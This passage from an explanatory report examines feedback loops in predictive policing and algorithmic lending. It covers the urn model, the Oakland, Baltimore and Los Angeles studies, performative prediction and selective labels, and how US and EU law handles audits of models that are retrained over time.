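### Loops can also remove errors

Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends one item to 1,000 users in two groups and retrains its model after every round. In the version with a feature loop, both groups were equally interested in the item, but the records understated the second group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Recommendations produced new, accurate records of what people clicked on, and the understatement had disappeared after 50,000 steps.

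In the version with a sampling loop, users who received no recommendation left. A newcomer replaced each of them and was more likely to come from whichever group was larger at the time. The second group, which was less interested in the item on average, shrank from 504 users to 89, even though the model did not use group membership.

The model loop fell between these two. The platform learned only from users to whom it had recommended the item, so its predictions became accurate quickly for the first group and much more slowly for the second.

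The researchers chose the rules of these simulations, so the results show what can happen, not how often it happens. The feature loop helped because the new records were more accurate than the old ones. If the platform had also misrecorded the second group's clicks, collecting more data would not have corrected the error.

### The urn model of police patrols

The best-known mathematical account of a harmful loop concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where officers patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent a police district with two areas, A and B, as an urn:

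1. The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, in proportion to past crime records.
2. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and an officer patrols the matching area.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains a ball of that colour.

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The right split of patrols is then half and half, but the urn does not generally converge to that split. The share of red balls settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. With ten of each, area A ends up with between 29% and 71% of patrols in 95% of cases. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the final share of red is 60% on average, so the original imbalance tends to persist.

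Now suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If x is A's share of the balls, the share of new balls that are red is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

At x = 0.5, 47.6% of new balls are red, which is A's true share of crime. But once x has fallen to 47.6%, only 45.2% of new balls are red, so x keeps falling. The share of new balls that are red is less than x for every x between 0 and 1, so in the end all patrols go to B.

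Reaching that outcome can take a very long time, however. Ignoring chance, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. For A's share to fall from 50% to 10%, the number of black balls would have to grow by a factor of about 31 billion. When crime rates are this close, the more realistic danger is that the early records lock in the split.

The runaway is much faster when the areas' crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues also simulated urns whose balls each had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, using estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for two areas of Oakland, California. Patrols in proportion to these rates would send 56.7% of officers to the first area. Over 1,000 days, the urns converged on sending every officer to that area. Expiry keeps the number of balls small, so each new crime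 shifts the split further. A classifier that trains only on a short recent window may be vulnerable for the same reason.

### Adding reports from residents

Police also learn of crimes from residents, who can call from an area without a patrol. Suppose residents' reports reflect the true crime rates and count as much as the officers' own discoveries. Area A then contributes reports every day and discoveries on a share x of days, and B contributes reports every day and discoveries on the rest. The split is stable when

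x = 0.10(1 + x) / (0.10(1 + x) + 0.11(2 − x))

which gives x = 0.464. Area A receives 46.4% of patrols instead of 47.6%, a small error. With crime rates of 10% and 20%, the same equation gives A 26.8% of patrols when its true share is 33.3%. Reports from residents therefore stop the runaway but leave a distortion, which in this example grows as the two crime rates move apart.

### Discarding records in proportion to patrols

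Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some of the crimes that officers discover. A record from one area stays in the data with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. On any given day, the chance of adding a record is then

- for A: x × 0.10 × (1 − x)
- for B: (1 − x) × 0.11 × x

Both expressions contain the factor x(1 − x), which cancels, so new records arrive in the ratio 10 to 11 whatever the current split, and A's share moves towards 10/21, or 47.6%.

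Suppose officers make 900 patrols in area A and 100 in area B, and find a crime on 10% of patrols in each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Keeping 10% of the records from A and 90% of those from B leaves 9 from each area, but discards 82 of the 100 records. The operator could instead keep them all and give each a weight inversely proportional to how often officers patrol its area. A lender can similarly give more weight to borrowers who had little chance of a loan. If the data also include residents' reports, the operator discards only the officers' discoveries and gives more weight to reports from the area without a patrol that day.

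The correction rests on several assumptions:

- Officers find crime in proportion to its true rate wherever they patrol.
- Residents report crime in proportion to its true rate.
- Patrols do not change how much crime there is.
- Every area has some chance of a patrol, and the operator knows that chance.

The last of these fails if the software always sends officers to the highest-ranked places. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may not work if recorded crime does not track actual crime.

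The correction was also tested on PredPol, a commercial program that models crimes like earthquakes, with each one temporarily raising the predicted risk of another nearby. In 300 simulated one-year runs, the uncorrected program's split of patrols between two areas varied widely from run to run. With the correction, the split still varied a lot, but around the right value.

### Why a lender gets stuck instead

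The runaway occurs because the urn model uses the number of crimes found without accounting for the number of patrols. In the last example, 90 crimes in 900 patrols is the same rate as 10 crimes in 100 patrols, so a model that learned rates would score both areas the same. Credit models usually learn rates, since they estimate the chance that an applicant will repay, so lending more to group A does not by itself make its members look more reliable.

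A lender's feedback loop is more likely to leave a mistaken belief in place, because the lender never tests it. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) describes a bank that must keep its risk of a large loss below a limit. In a simplified version, the bank expects to earn 2 on average from lending to a group and may run at most a 5% risk of losing more than 10. It can therefore lend only if it believes that the standard deviation of its returns is at most 12/1.645, or about 7.3. If the true figure is 6 for both groups but the bank believes it is 9 for group B, it refuses group B every time and sees no repayments that could correct its estimate. Group B is served instead by a lender with higher interest rates.

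A temporary subsidy that covers part of the losses would let the bank lend, learn the true risk and then keep lending without the subsidy. Bouyamourn and Tolbert cite evidence that African-American and Hispanic borrowers, even those with good credit records, are concentrated at high-cost lenders. Their model would explain this, but so would differences in marketing or in where banks open branches.

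### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) made the argument about feedback loops in policing widely known. They compared drug arrests in Oakland with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-White, low-income neighbourhoods as elsewhere, while estimated drug use was fairly even across the city. They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of White people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

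This disparity came from the algorithm reproducing a pattern that already existed, not from a loop, because patrols had no effect on the records in that simulation. Lum and Isaac simulated the loop separately by adding 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent officers. The predicted crime rate in targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The size of this effect depends on the 20% increase, which they assumed.

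One criticism is that drug use at home is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. HRDAG, Lum's organisation, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, and that the feedback loop would make even representative data unrepresentative. The second reply is correct given the assumption about extra discoveries, but it does not support the estimate that the algorithm would target Black people twice as often. The Markup (2021) also notes that the study did not use predictions from a deployed system.

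### Baltimore

A simulation of Baltimore produced less uniform results. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with two versions of hot-spot policing, an older approach that maps where past crimes were densest. One version used a month of records and the other a year. Each method allocated officers for 300 days from January 2019 in eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports counted. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, so two officers had a 75% chance.

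PredPol had the highest average detection rate in seven of the eight settings, and the smallest average gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods during the simulation in all eight. With a month of records, this happened in six settings, and with a year of records, in three. This fits the urn model, in which a shorter memory speeds up the feedback loop.

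Black neighbourhoods had more police on average in most of the simulations. But when the methods used all crime records, policing mostly shifted towards White neighbourhoods over the 300 days. When PredPol used only aggravated assault records, it shifted policing towards Black neighbourhoods. A feedback loop amplifies whatever differences the records contain, and these depend on the city and the type of crime.

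The loop's contribution to the trend is hard to determine. The simulation used real crimes, whose locations changed during the year, and Semsar and colleagues accept that longer runs would make the effects of these changes harder to separate from those of the loop. They also treated police records as a complete list of crimes and assumed that residents everywhere were equally likely to report one. A cleaner test is to run the same days again with records that do not depend on patrols. Semsar and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Chapman and colleagues did something similar with randomly scattered crimes. Hot spots formed only when patrols affected the records.

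### What the field shows

Independent field studies are rare, which The Markup attributes to companies not releasing their raw data. The main experiment took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler report in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that officers received a daily map of 20 small target areas, picked by either the algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or within the target areas (p = 0.40). Arrests and reported crime in the target areas both roughly doubled on the algorithm's days, and the number of arrests per crime was the same or lower.

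Two of the three researchers co-founded PredPol. Isaac (2018), who co-wrote the Oakland study, objects in *Human in the Loop* that the researchers counted arrests for every type of crime, although the algorithm targeted only burglary and car-related theft. He adds that failing to find a difference does not prove there is none.

The two kinds of day alternated in the same divisions, so crimes recorded on both presumably went into the same files. A loop through those files would have affected both maps, so comparing the days could not reveal it. The algorithm also used crimes reported by the public, for which the urn model predicts a weaker loop than for crimes discovered by police.

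Isaac tested whether the final digits of property-crime counts became less evenly distributed, which can be a sign of altered numbers. He found no significant change while the software was in use. In one division the irregularity grew afterwards, but his table shows this as significant only at the 10% level. The test is designed to detect manipulation, so it would miss a feedback loop in which nobody altered the records.

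The field evidence is better for separate steps in the chain. Isaac reports that New York police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003, after a change in enforcement strategy, with the most arrests in predominantly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Where officers look clearly affects what the records contain. He also cites a study of 26 large US cities in which a 10% increase in officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which households reported thefts. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected after police officers beat Frank Jude. Residents' reports therefore depend partly on policing, contrary to an assumption behind the urn correction.

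Baumann cites a 2021 investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That disparity could have come from the original crime records, without any feedback loop. No study described here has followed a deployed system over time and measured how much of a growing gap between groups its own decisions caused.

### When a loan changes the borrower

Loans can change the borrowers themselves, whereas patrols in the urn model change the records but not the amount of crime. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses a version of a lending model that Lydia Liu and colleagues introduced in 2018, in which each decision alters the applicant's credit score. Liu and her colleagues showed that a fairness rule such as parity can harm the group it is meant to help, even where a lender seeking only profit would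 not harm it.

Suppose repaying one of the invented lender's loans raises a borrower's credit score by 10 points, defaulting lowers it by 20, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. A borrower with a chance q of repaying gains on average only if 10q exceeds 20(1 − q), so q must be above two-thirds. A lender with accurate estimates and a threshold of 0.7 makes no loans to borrowers whose chance of repaying is below two-thirds, but a parity rule can require such loans.

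The table compares the lender's current decisions with two ways of closing the parity gap. In the first, taken from the earlier trade-off example, the lender moves 48 loans from group A to group B. In the second, it approves 80 of group B's refused applicants, chosen at random.

| | Parity gap | Average change in score, group A | Average change in score, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present decisions | 0.20 | +3.5 | +2.1 |
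| Moving 48 loans | 0 | +3.8 | +1.3 |
| Approving 80 at random | 0 | +3.5 | −0.8 |

Moving 48 loans from group A to group B closes the parity gap but makes the groups' credit scores diverge faster, because the loans that group A loses and group B gains are likely to fail. If the lender's next model relies on credit scores, group B will look riskier than it would have without the parity rule.

The result depends on how much a default lowers a borrower's credit score. If the drop were only 5 points, moving the 48 loans would increase group B's average gain from 2.55 to 2.76 points and reduce group A's from 4.25 to 3.99. A lender would need real data on what happens to borrowers to know which case applies. Credit scores also don't measure any benefits of the loans themselves.

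Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated such effects over longer periods in 2020. Pagan and colleagues cite that work as finding that fairness constraints can widen the gap between groups. In one of the simulations, too few inspectors cover several sites, and incidents fall where they inspect and rise where they do not. This loop balances itself, because a fall in incidents at one site gives inspectors a reason to move to another. If patrols deter crime, policing also has a balancing loop, which counteracts the loop in the urn model. In the Los Angeles experiment, crime fell by 7.4% at an average level of patrol on the algorithm's days, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from the 3.5% fall on the analyst's days.

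### Predictions that help to bring about their own outcomes

The general theory of models that change what they predict is called performative prediction. Each model θ produces its own population, D(θ), and the operator retrains on that population, which changes it again. A model is stable if it is the best model for the population that it produces. Retraining leads to such a point if

εβ/γ < 1

Here ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β how strongly the training objective responds to a change in the data, and γ how sharply the objective singles out one best model. When the condition holds, each retraining changes the model less than the one before, and the changes approach zero.

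A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose a lender charges a group more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the extra interest causes some of those defaults. Without the extra interest, 10% of borrowers in each group would default. In group A, the extra interest adds half the predicted default rate to the actual rate. In group B, where people have fewer savings, it adds three-quarters. The lender starts by predicting 10% for both groups, then each month predicts the rate it observed in each group the month before.

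| Month | Group A, predicted and actual | Group B, predicted and actual | Error for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% and 15.0% | 10.0% and 17.5% | 7.5 points |
| 2 | 15.0% and 17.5% | 17.5% and 23.1% | 5.6 points |
| 6 | 19.7% and 19.8% | 32.9% and 34.7% | 1.8 points |
| 12 | 20.0% and 20.0% | 38.7% and 39.0% | 0.3 points |

The predictions become more accurate while defaults in group B rise towards 40%. An auditor who checked only calibration would see the model improve every month. Both groups would have had the same default rate if the lender had charged no extra interest.

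Selective labels add another problem because the lender retrains only on people it accepted. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this retraining can move the model as far from the right one as the permitted range allows, even if nobody's behaviour changes. In their example, every applicant would repay. One applicant in ten has a feature equal to 1 and the rest have −1. The model multiplies the feature by a weight that cannot be negative, and accepts anyone whose result is at least 0. Trained on everyone, the weight would be 0 and the lender would accept all applicants. With any positive weight, it accepts only the tenth whose feature is 1. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight to its maximum and the lender keeps refusing the other nine-tenths. The example is contrived, since most models could learn that everybody repays, but it shows that a perfect repayment record among accepted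 applicants can reinforce a bad rule.

Their remedy assumes that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If accepted applicants with a certain score repay 70% of the time, and the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of score, then a refused applicant who scores one unit lower has a chance between 55% and 85%. The method trains on actual outcomes for accepted applicants and on the worst case within this kind of range for refused ones. In a simulated market with 400 rounds of retraining, it ended closer to the model that would have resulted from training on everyone's outcomes than any other method that lacked that data. Pooling data from earlier models hardly improved on using accepted cases alone.

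The lender cannot learn the 0.15 figure from accepted applicants, but could estimate it by lending to a small random sample. The guarantee also only keeps the method near a stable model, and the interest example shows that such a model may be undesirable.

### A better score and a worse outcome

Sampling loops can mislead an auditor even when every label is available. Suppose refusals discourage people in group B, and over a year its monthly figures change as follows, while nothing changes in group A:

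| Group B | Month 1 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 250 |
| Applicants who would repay | 160 | 120 |
| Loans | 120 | 100 |
| Loans repaid | 108 | 90 |
| Parity gap | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.075 | 0 |
| Precision gap | 0 | 0 |

The parity gap has halved and the equal-opportunity gap has disappeared, but the group receives 20 fewer loans a month, and 40 people a month who would have repaid no longer apply. Both measures improved because the lender would have refused most of the people who stopped applying.

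A gap can also shrink on its way to reversing. In the Baltimore simulations, whenever the racial gap narrowed, patrols were shifting from the group that initially received more of them to the other group. An auditor who recorded only the size of the gap would have seen progress, while one who also recorded which group received more patrols would have seen a steady shift that might continue past zero.

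Different loops need different checks:

- Plot the number of applicants and of good loans in each group beside every discrimination score. A fall in either can reveal a sampling loop.
- Make a small share of decisions at random, and compare what these cases show with the ordinary records. A difference points to a loop through the training set.
- Compare the records with a source that the decisions cannot affect, as Lum and Isaac did with a health survey.
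- Follow applicants who scored just above and just below the threshold. Someone at 0.71 and someone at 0.69 are nearly alike except for the decision, so a difference in their finances a year later is probably its effect.
- Offer a random few borrowers a lower interest rate. If they default less often than similar borrowers, the price is causing some of the defaults that the model predicts.
- Simulate the next year twice from the same starting data, once with decisions feeding into the records and once without, and report gaps with their signs.

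The comparison at the threshold needs information on refused applicants, which a lender might get from a credit bureau. It also applies only to borderline cases. An applicant with a score of 0.3 may react to a loan quite differently from one with a score of 0.7, and of the items listed, only the random decisions would give the lender evidence about applicants far from the threshold.

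## What the law asks of models that change

Legal rules on automated decisions mostly use the simplest discrimination score or none. Federal guidelines on hiring and New York City's audit law use the selection ratio, which an employer can compute without waiting for labels. Colorado's new act and the European Union's AI Act don't prescribe a score. The rules differ on when a changed model needs a new test, and several have changed since 2025.

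### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 limit comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four US federal agencies adopted jointly. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard the difference as evidence of adverse impact. The invented lender's ratio of 0.60 fails this test. To pass, the lender would have to accept 160 people from group B instead of 120. But the Guidelines cover only employment, so they would not apply to these 1,000 loan applicants.

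An employer that fails the test can keep its selection procedure if it has validated the procedure, usually by showing that it predicts job performance. If two procedures are about equally valid, the employer should use the one with the smaller adverse impact.

The limit of 0.8 also has exceptions in both directions. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 8 women, the ratio is 0.75, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The Guidelines allow for such cases, where the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. A ratio above 0.8 can indicate adverse impact if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice. Selection rates of 50% and 42% give a ratio of 0.84, but if 4,800 people from the second group apply each year, 384 fewer of them are hired than would be at the first group's rate.

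Employers should check for adverse impact at least once a year, but when the model changes every month, a yearly figure can hide a low ratio in the current model. Suppose an employer selects 50% of group A all year, and 30% of group B for six months and 50% for the other six. If the number of applicants is steady, the yearly ratio is 0.80, which just meets the four-fifths threshold. The order of the two periods doesn't change that ratio, but if the 30% months came last, the current model's ratio is 0.60.

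Under another provision, known as the "bottom line", the agencies usually won't examine the separate steps of a hiring process if the whole process passes, so a change in a single model can go unnoticed. Suppose a screening model passes 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and interviewers then hire half of the remaining candidates from A and three-quarters of those from B. The overall rates are 25% and 22.5%, a ratio of 0.90, so the agencies would normally take no action over the model's own ratio of 0.60.

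The 1978 Guidelines set no fixed date for repeating a validity study. Whether a study is outdated depends on all the circumstances, including changes in the job and the labour market. Population change is therefore a reason to re-examine a study, but the Guidelines do not specify how much change is enough.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact is the legal doctrine behind the four-fifths rule. It makes an employer liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes one group and that the employer can't justify, even without proof of intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, to include the doctrine, and Congress added it to the statute in 1991. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges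 EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026).

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluding that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to consider race to avoid liability. In its view, disparate impact should serve only to detect practices that likely reflect intentional discrimination, and an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way to pursue a valid purpose.

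This reading is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where the employer lost even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of discriminatory intent, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain the outcome, but the Court's stated reasoning was that good intentions do not excuse a practice with unjustified effects.

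Federal agencies have since begun to dismantle the Guidelines:

- The Department of Labor removed its copy on 26 October 2026, through *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026). The rule leaves other agencies' copies in place.
- The federal personnel office, OPM, issued a rule deleting references to the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations.
- The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned a final rule for November 2026 that would withdraw the interpretive parts from January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent the withdrawal to the White House for review.

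The retreat has not been entirely consistent. On 24 June 2026, two weeks after the opinion, the White House office that reviews regulations extended its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping rules to June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

Employers can still face lawsuits because the Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). The law firm Reed Smith expects much less federal enforcement and says employers may be tempted to cut back their four-fifths calculations. An employer that stops measuring would save some money but might first learn of a gap in selection rates when an applicant sues.

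### When separate thresholds count as unequal treatment

In the earlier trade-off example, the lender closed its parity gap by setting a higher threshold for group A than for group B. If an employer did the same, some applicants would lose a job purely because of their group, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a model's score counts as such a test, an employer can't use FABBOO or any other method that sets a separate threshold for each group. Fair-lending law creates a similar obstacle for US lenders.

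An employer can also break the law by changing results after seeing them. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for expecting to lose such a lawsuit. The Court added that when designing a test, employers may still consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity.

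That distinction is less clear for a model that an employer updates every month, because each new version comes after the last month's results but before the next month's applicants. Adjusting the next version looks more like designing an exam than discarding one, because nobody loses a result they have already earned. Courts could still disagree if the employer's only reason for the change was the racial make-up of last month's hires.

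Methods that use group membership only in training, such as reweighting, are easier to defend because the finished model treats identical applicants alike. But the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, reweighting by race would also be unlawful.

Under the same opinion, an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can support an inference of discrimination. But an employer that picks one of two equally accurate updates because of its smaller racial effect seems to be doing what the opinion condemns elsewhere. The safest course may be to choose on documented grounds such as accuracy or cost, which leaves little room for deliberately narrowing a racial gap.

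### New York's yearly audit

Employers in New York City may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced this rule, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule, and the employer publishes a summary of the results. For tools that give scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

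The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer with the invented lender's figures could publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help a rejected applicant bring a claim under other laws. The law also sets no separate deadline for a new audit after an update, so an owner who retrains a tool monthly could use a dozen versions after a single audit.

### Colorado before and after

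As Liu summarises it, Colorado's 2024 act would have required an impact assessment at deployment, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification of the model. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that Colorado replaced the act weeks before its start date of 30 June 2026, so it never took effect.

The new law applies from 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. It drops the impact assessments and, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the main duties that replace them:

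- Developers must tell the firms that use their systems about material updates.
- Developers and users must keep records of their compliance for at least three years.
- Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the firm must explain the system's role to the person concerned.
- That person can correct wrong data and request a human review.

The new law covers lending, so it would apply to the invented lender if it operated in Colorado. But if the lender builds its own model, the duty to announce updates has little effect, because there is no separate developer to notify it. A human review may help one refused applicant, but it won't reveal a gap between groups. Discrimination remains illegal under other laws. If the three years of records include version numbers, they could help a court establish which version of the model made a disputed decision.

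### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which classifies hiring systems and most credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, is the only one of these laws with a provision written specifically for models that learn after release. Article 15 requires developers to design high-risk systems that keep learning so as to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Developers must also mitigate any feedback loop that remains.

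The invented lender has such a loop, because it learns about repayment only from people it accepted. The Act does not specify a remedy or how small the remaining risk must be. It is debatable whether a model "continues to learn" if staff retrain it offline and approve each new version by hand. If it does not, Article 15's rule on feedback loops may not apply, but each new version could still require a new assessment under Article 43.

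Article 43 requires a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before release and again after any substantial modification. For hiring and credit systems, the provider can do the assessment itself, which makes it cheaper but less independent than New York's audit. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance are not substantial modifications.

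A lender could use this exemption by documenting that it will retrain monthly on the same features and release only versions with a selection ratio of at least 0.8. Updates within those limits would not need a new assessment. Adding a new data source probably would need one if it affected compliance. Vague limits would make the exemption less protective, because a provider that documented only "monthly retraining" might claim that it had planned for almost any result.

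A change in the applicants is not a modification of the system, so it does not trigger a new assessment. Article 72 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, but Liu points out that the article does not specify what should trigger a review.

Measuring gaps also requires knowing who belongs to which group, and EU data protection law restricts the use of data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The provider must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needs them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.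 The deletion requirement is awkward for a model that changes every month, because the next update may create a new gap after the provider has deleted the data needed to find it. Sex and age are not restricted categories, so comparing men with women is easier.

These obligations were due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed them, and Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, advises insurers to prepare for December 2027. Insurance pricing and credit scoring are both on the list of high-risk uses.

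### When to audit again

These laws tie new tests to the calendar or to changes in the model. A third option is to test again when the population changes. For a lender that updates its model every month, the three compare as follows:

| What triggers an audit | Where the law uses it | Audits a year | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calendar | New York | 1 | Gaps that open between audits |
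| A change in the model | EU, if the change is substantial | Up to 12 | Gaps that open while the model stays the same |
| A change in the population | None of these laws | Depends on the alarm limit | Gaps caused by an update |

Calendar audits are the easiest to plan and enforce. The firm knows the cost and the date, and a regulator only has to check whether the last audit is more than a year old. A year of data also cuts the margin of error on the lender's parity gap from 0.06 to less than 0.02, although the yearly figure averages over twelve models. But a firm can meet its legal duty with an audit of a model it no longer uses.

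Rented models show most clearly how quickly an audit goes out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models from five providers decide whether to invest in fictional startups, in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026. A year after the first round, two of its four models had been retired and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth had the same name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and missed their own deadlines in both cases that could be checked.

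Facchini therefore argues for a new audit whenever the model changes, and for a version number on every response so that firms can tell when it has changed. The evidence that models disappear is stronger than the evidence that their bias changes, because only one model could be compared directly under the same name after a year. For that model, the old audit's finding about which founders the model favoured would still have been correct. A lender that trains its own model has an easier task because it decides when to update it.

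If each model change triggers an audit, a firm can match every decision to a test of the version that made it, but it has to test more often. If an outside audit cost $20,000, a lender that changed its model twelve times a year would pay $240,000 instead of $20,000 for a single annual audit, and it might put off useful updates to avoid the expense. By comparison, PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulations, reports an EEOC estimate that keeping records under the 1978 Guidelines costs each employer $398 a year. That estimate covers data entry but not validity studies, for which the Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

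The lender can reduce the cost by testing most updates itself. It can run the old and new models on last month's 1,000 applications and call in an auditor only if the gap widens by more than, say, 0.02. The old model should be the last version the auditor examined, not the previous month's. Otherwise, twelve updates that each widened the gap by 0.01 would all pass, although together they widened it by 0.12.

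When the population changes but the model does not, as happened in Cook County's southern suburbs, the change neither triggers a model-based audit nor alters the schedule of calendar-based ones. Liu would let market movements trigger audits there. Similarly, a lender could order an audit when repayment rates or applicant numbers in the two groups diverge.

Requiring an audit whenever a lender's applicants change would catch changes that the other triggers miss, but the lender could not predict how many audits it would have to pay for. A regulator would also find it harder to prove that a lender should have noticed such a change than to prove that it missed a yearly deadline. The lender would need to know applicants' groups all year round, but many US lenders can only guess at them, and EU rules may require lenders to delete the most sensitive data between checks.
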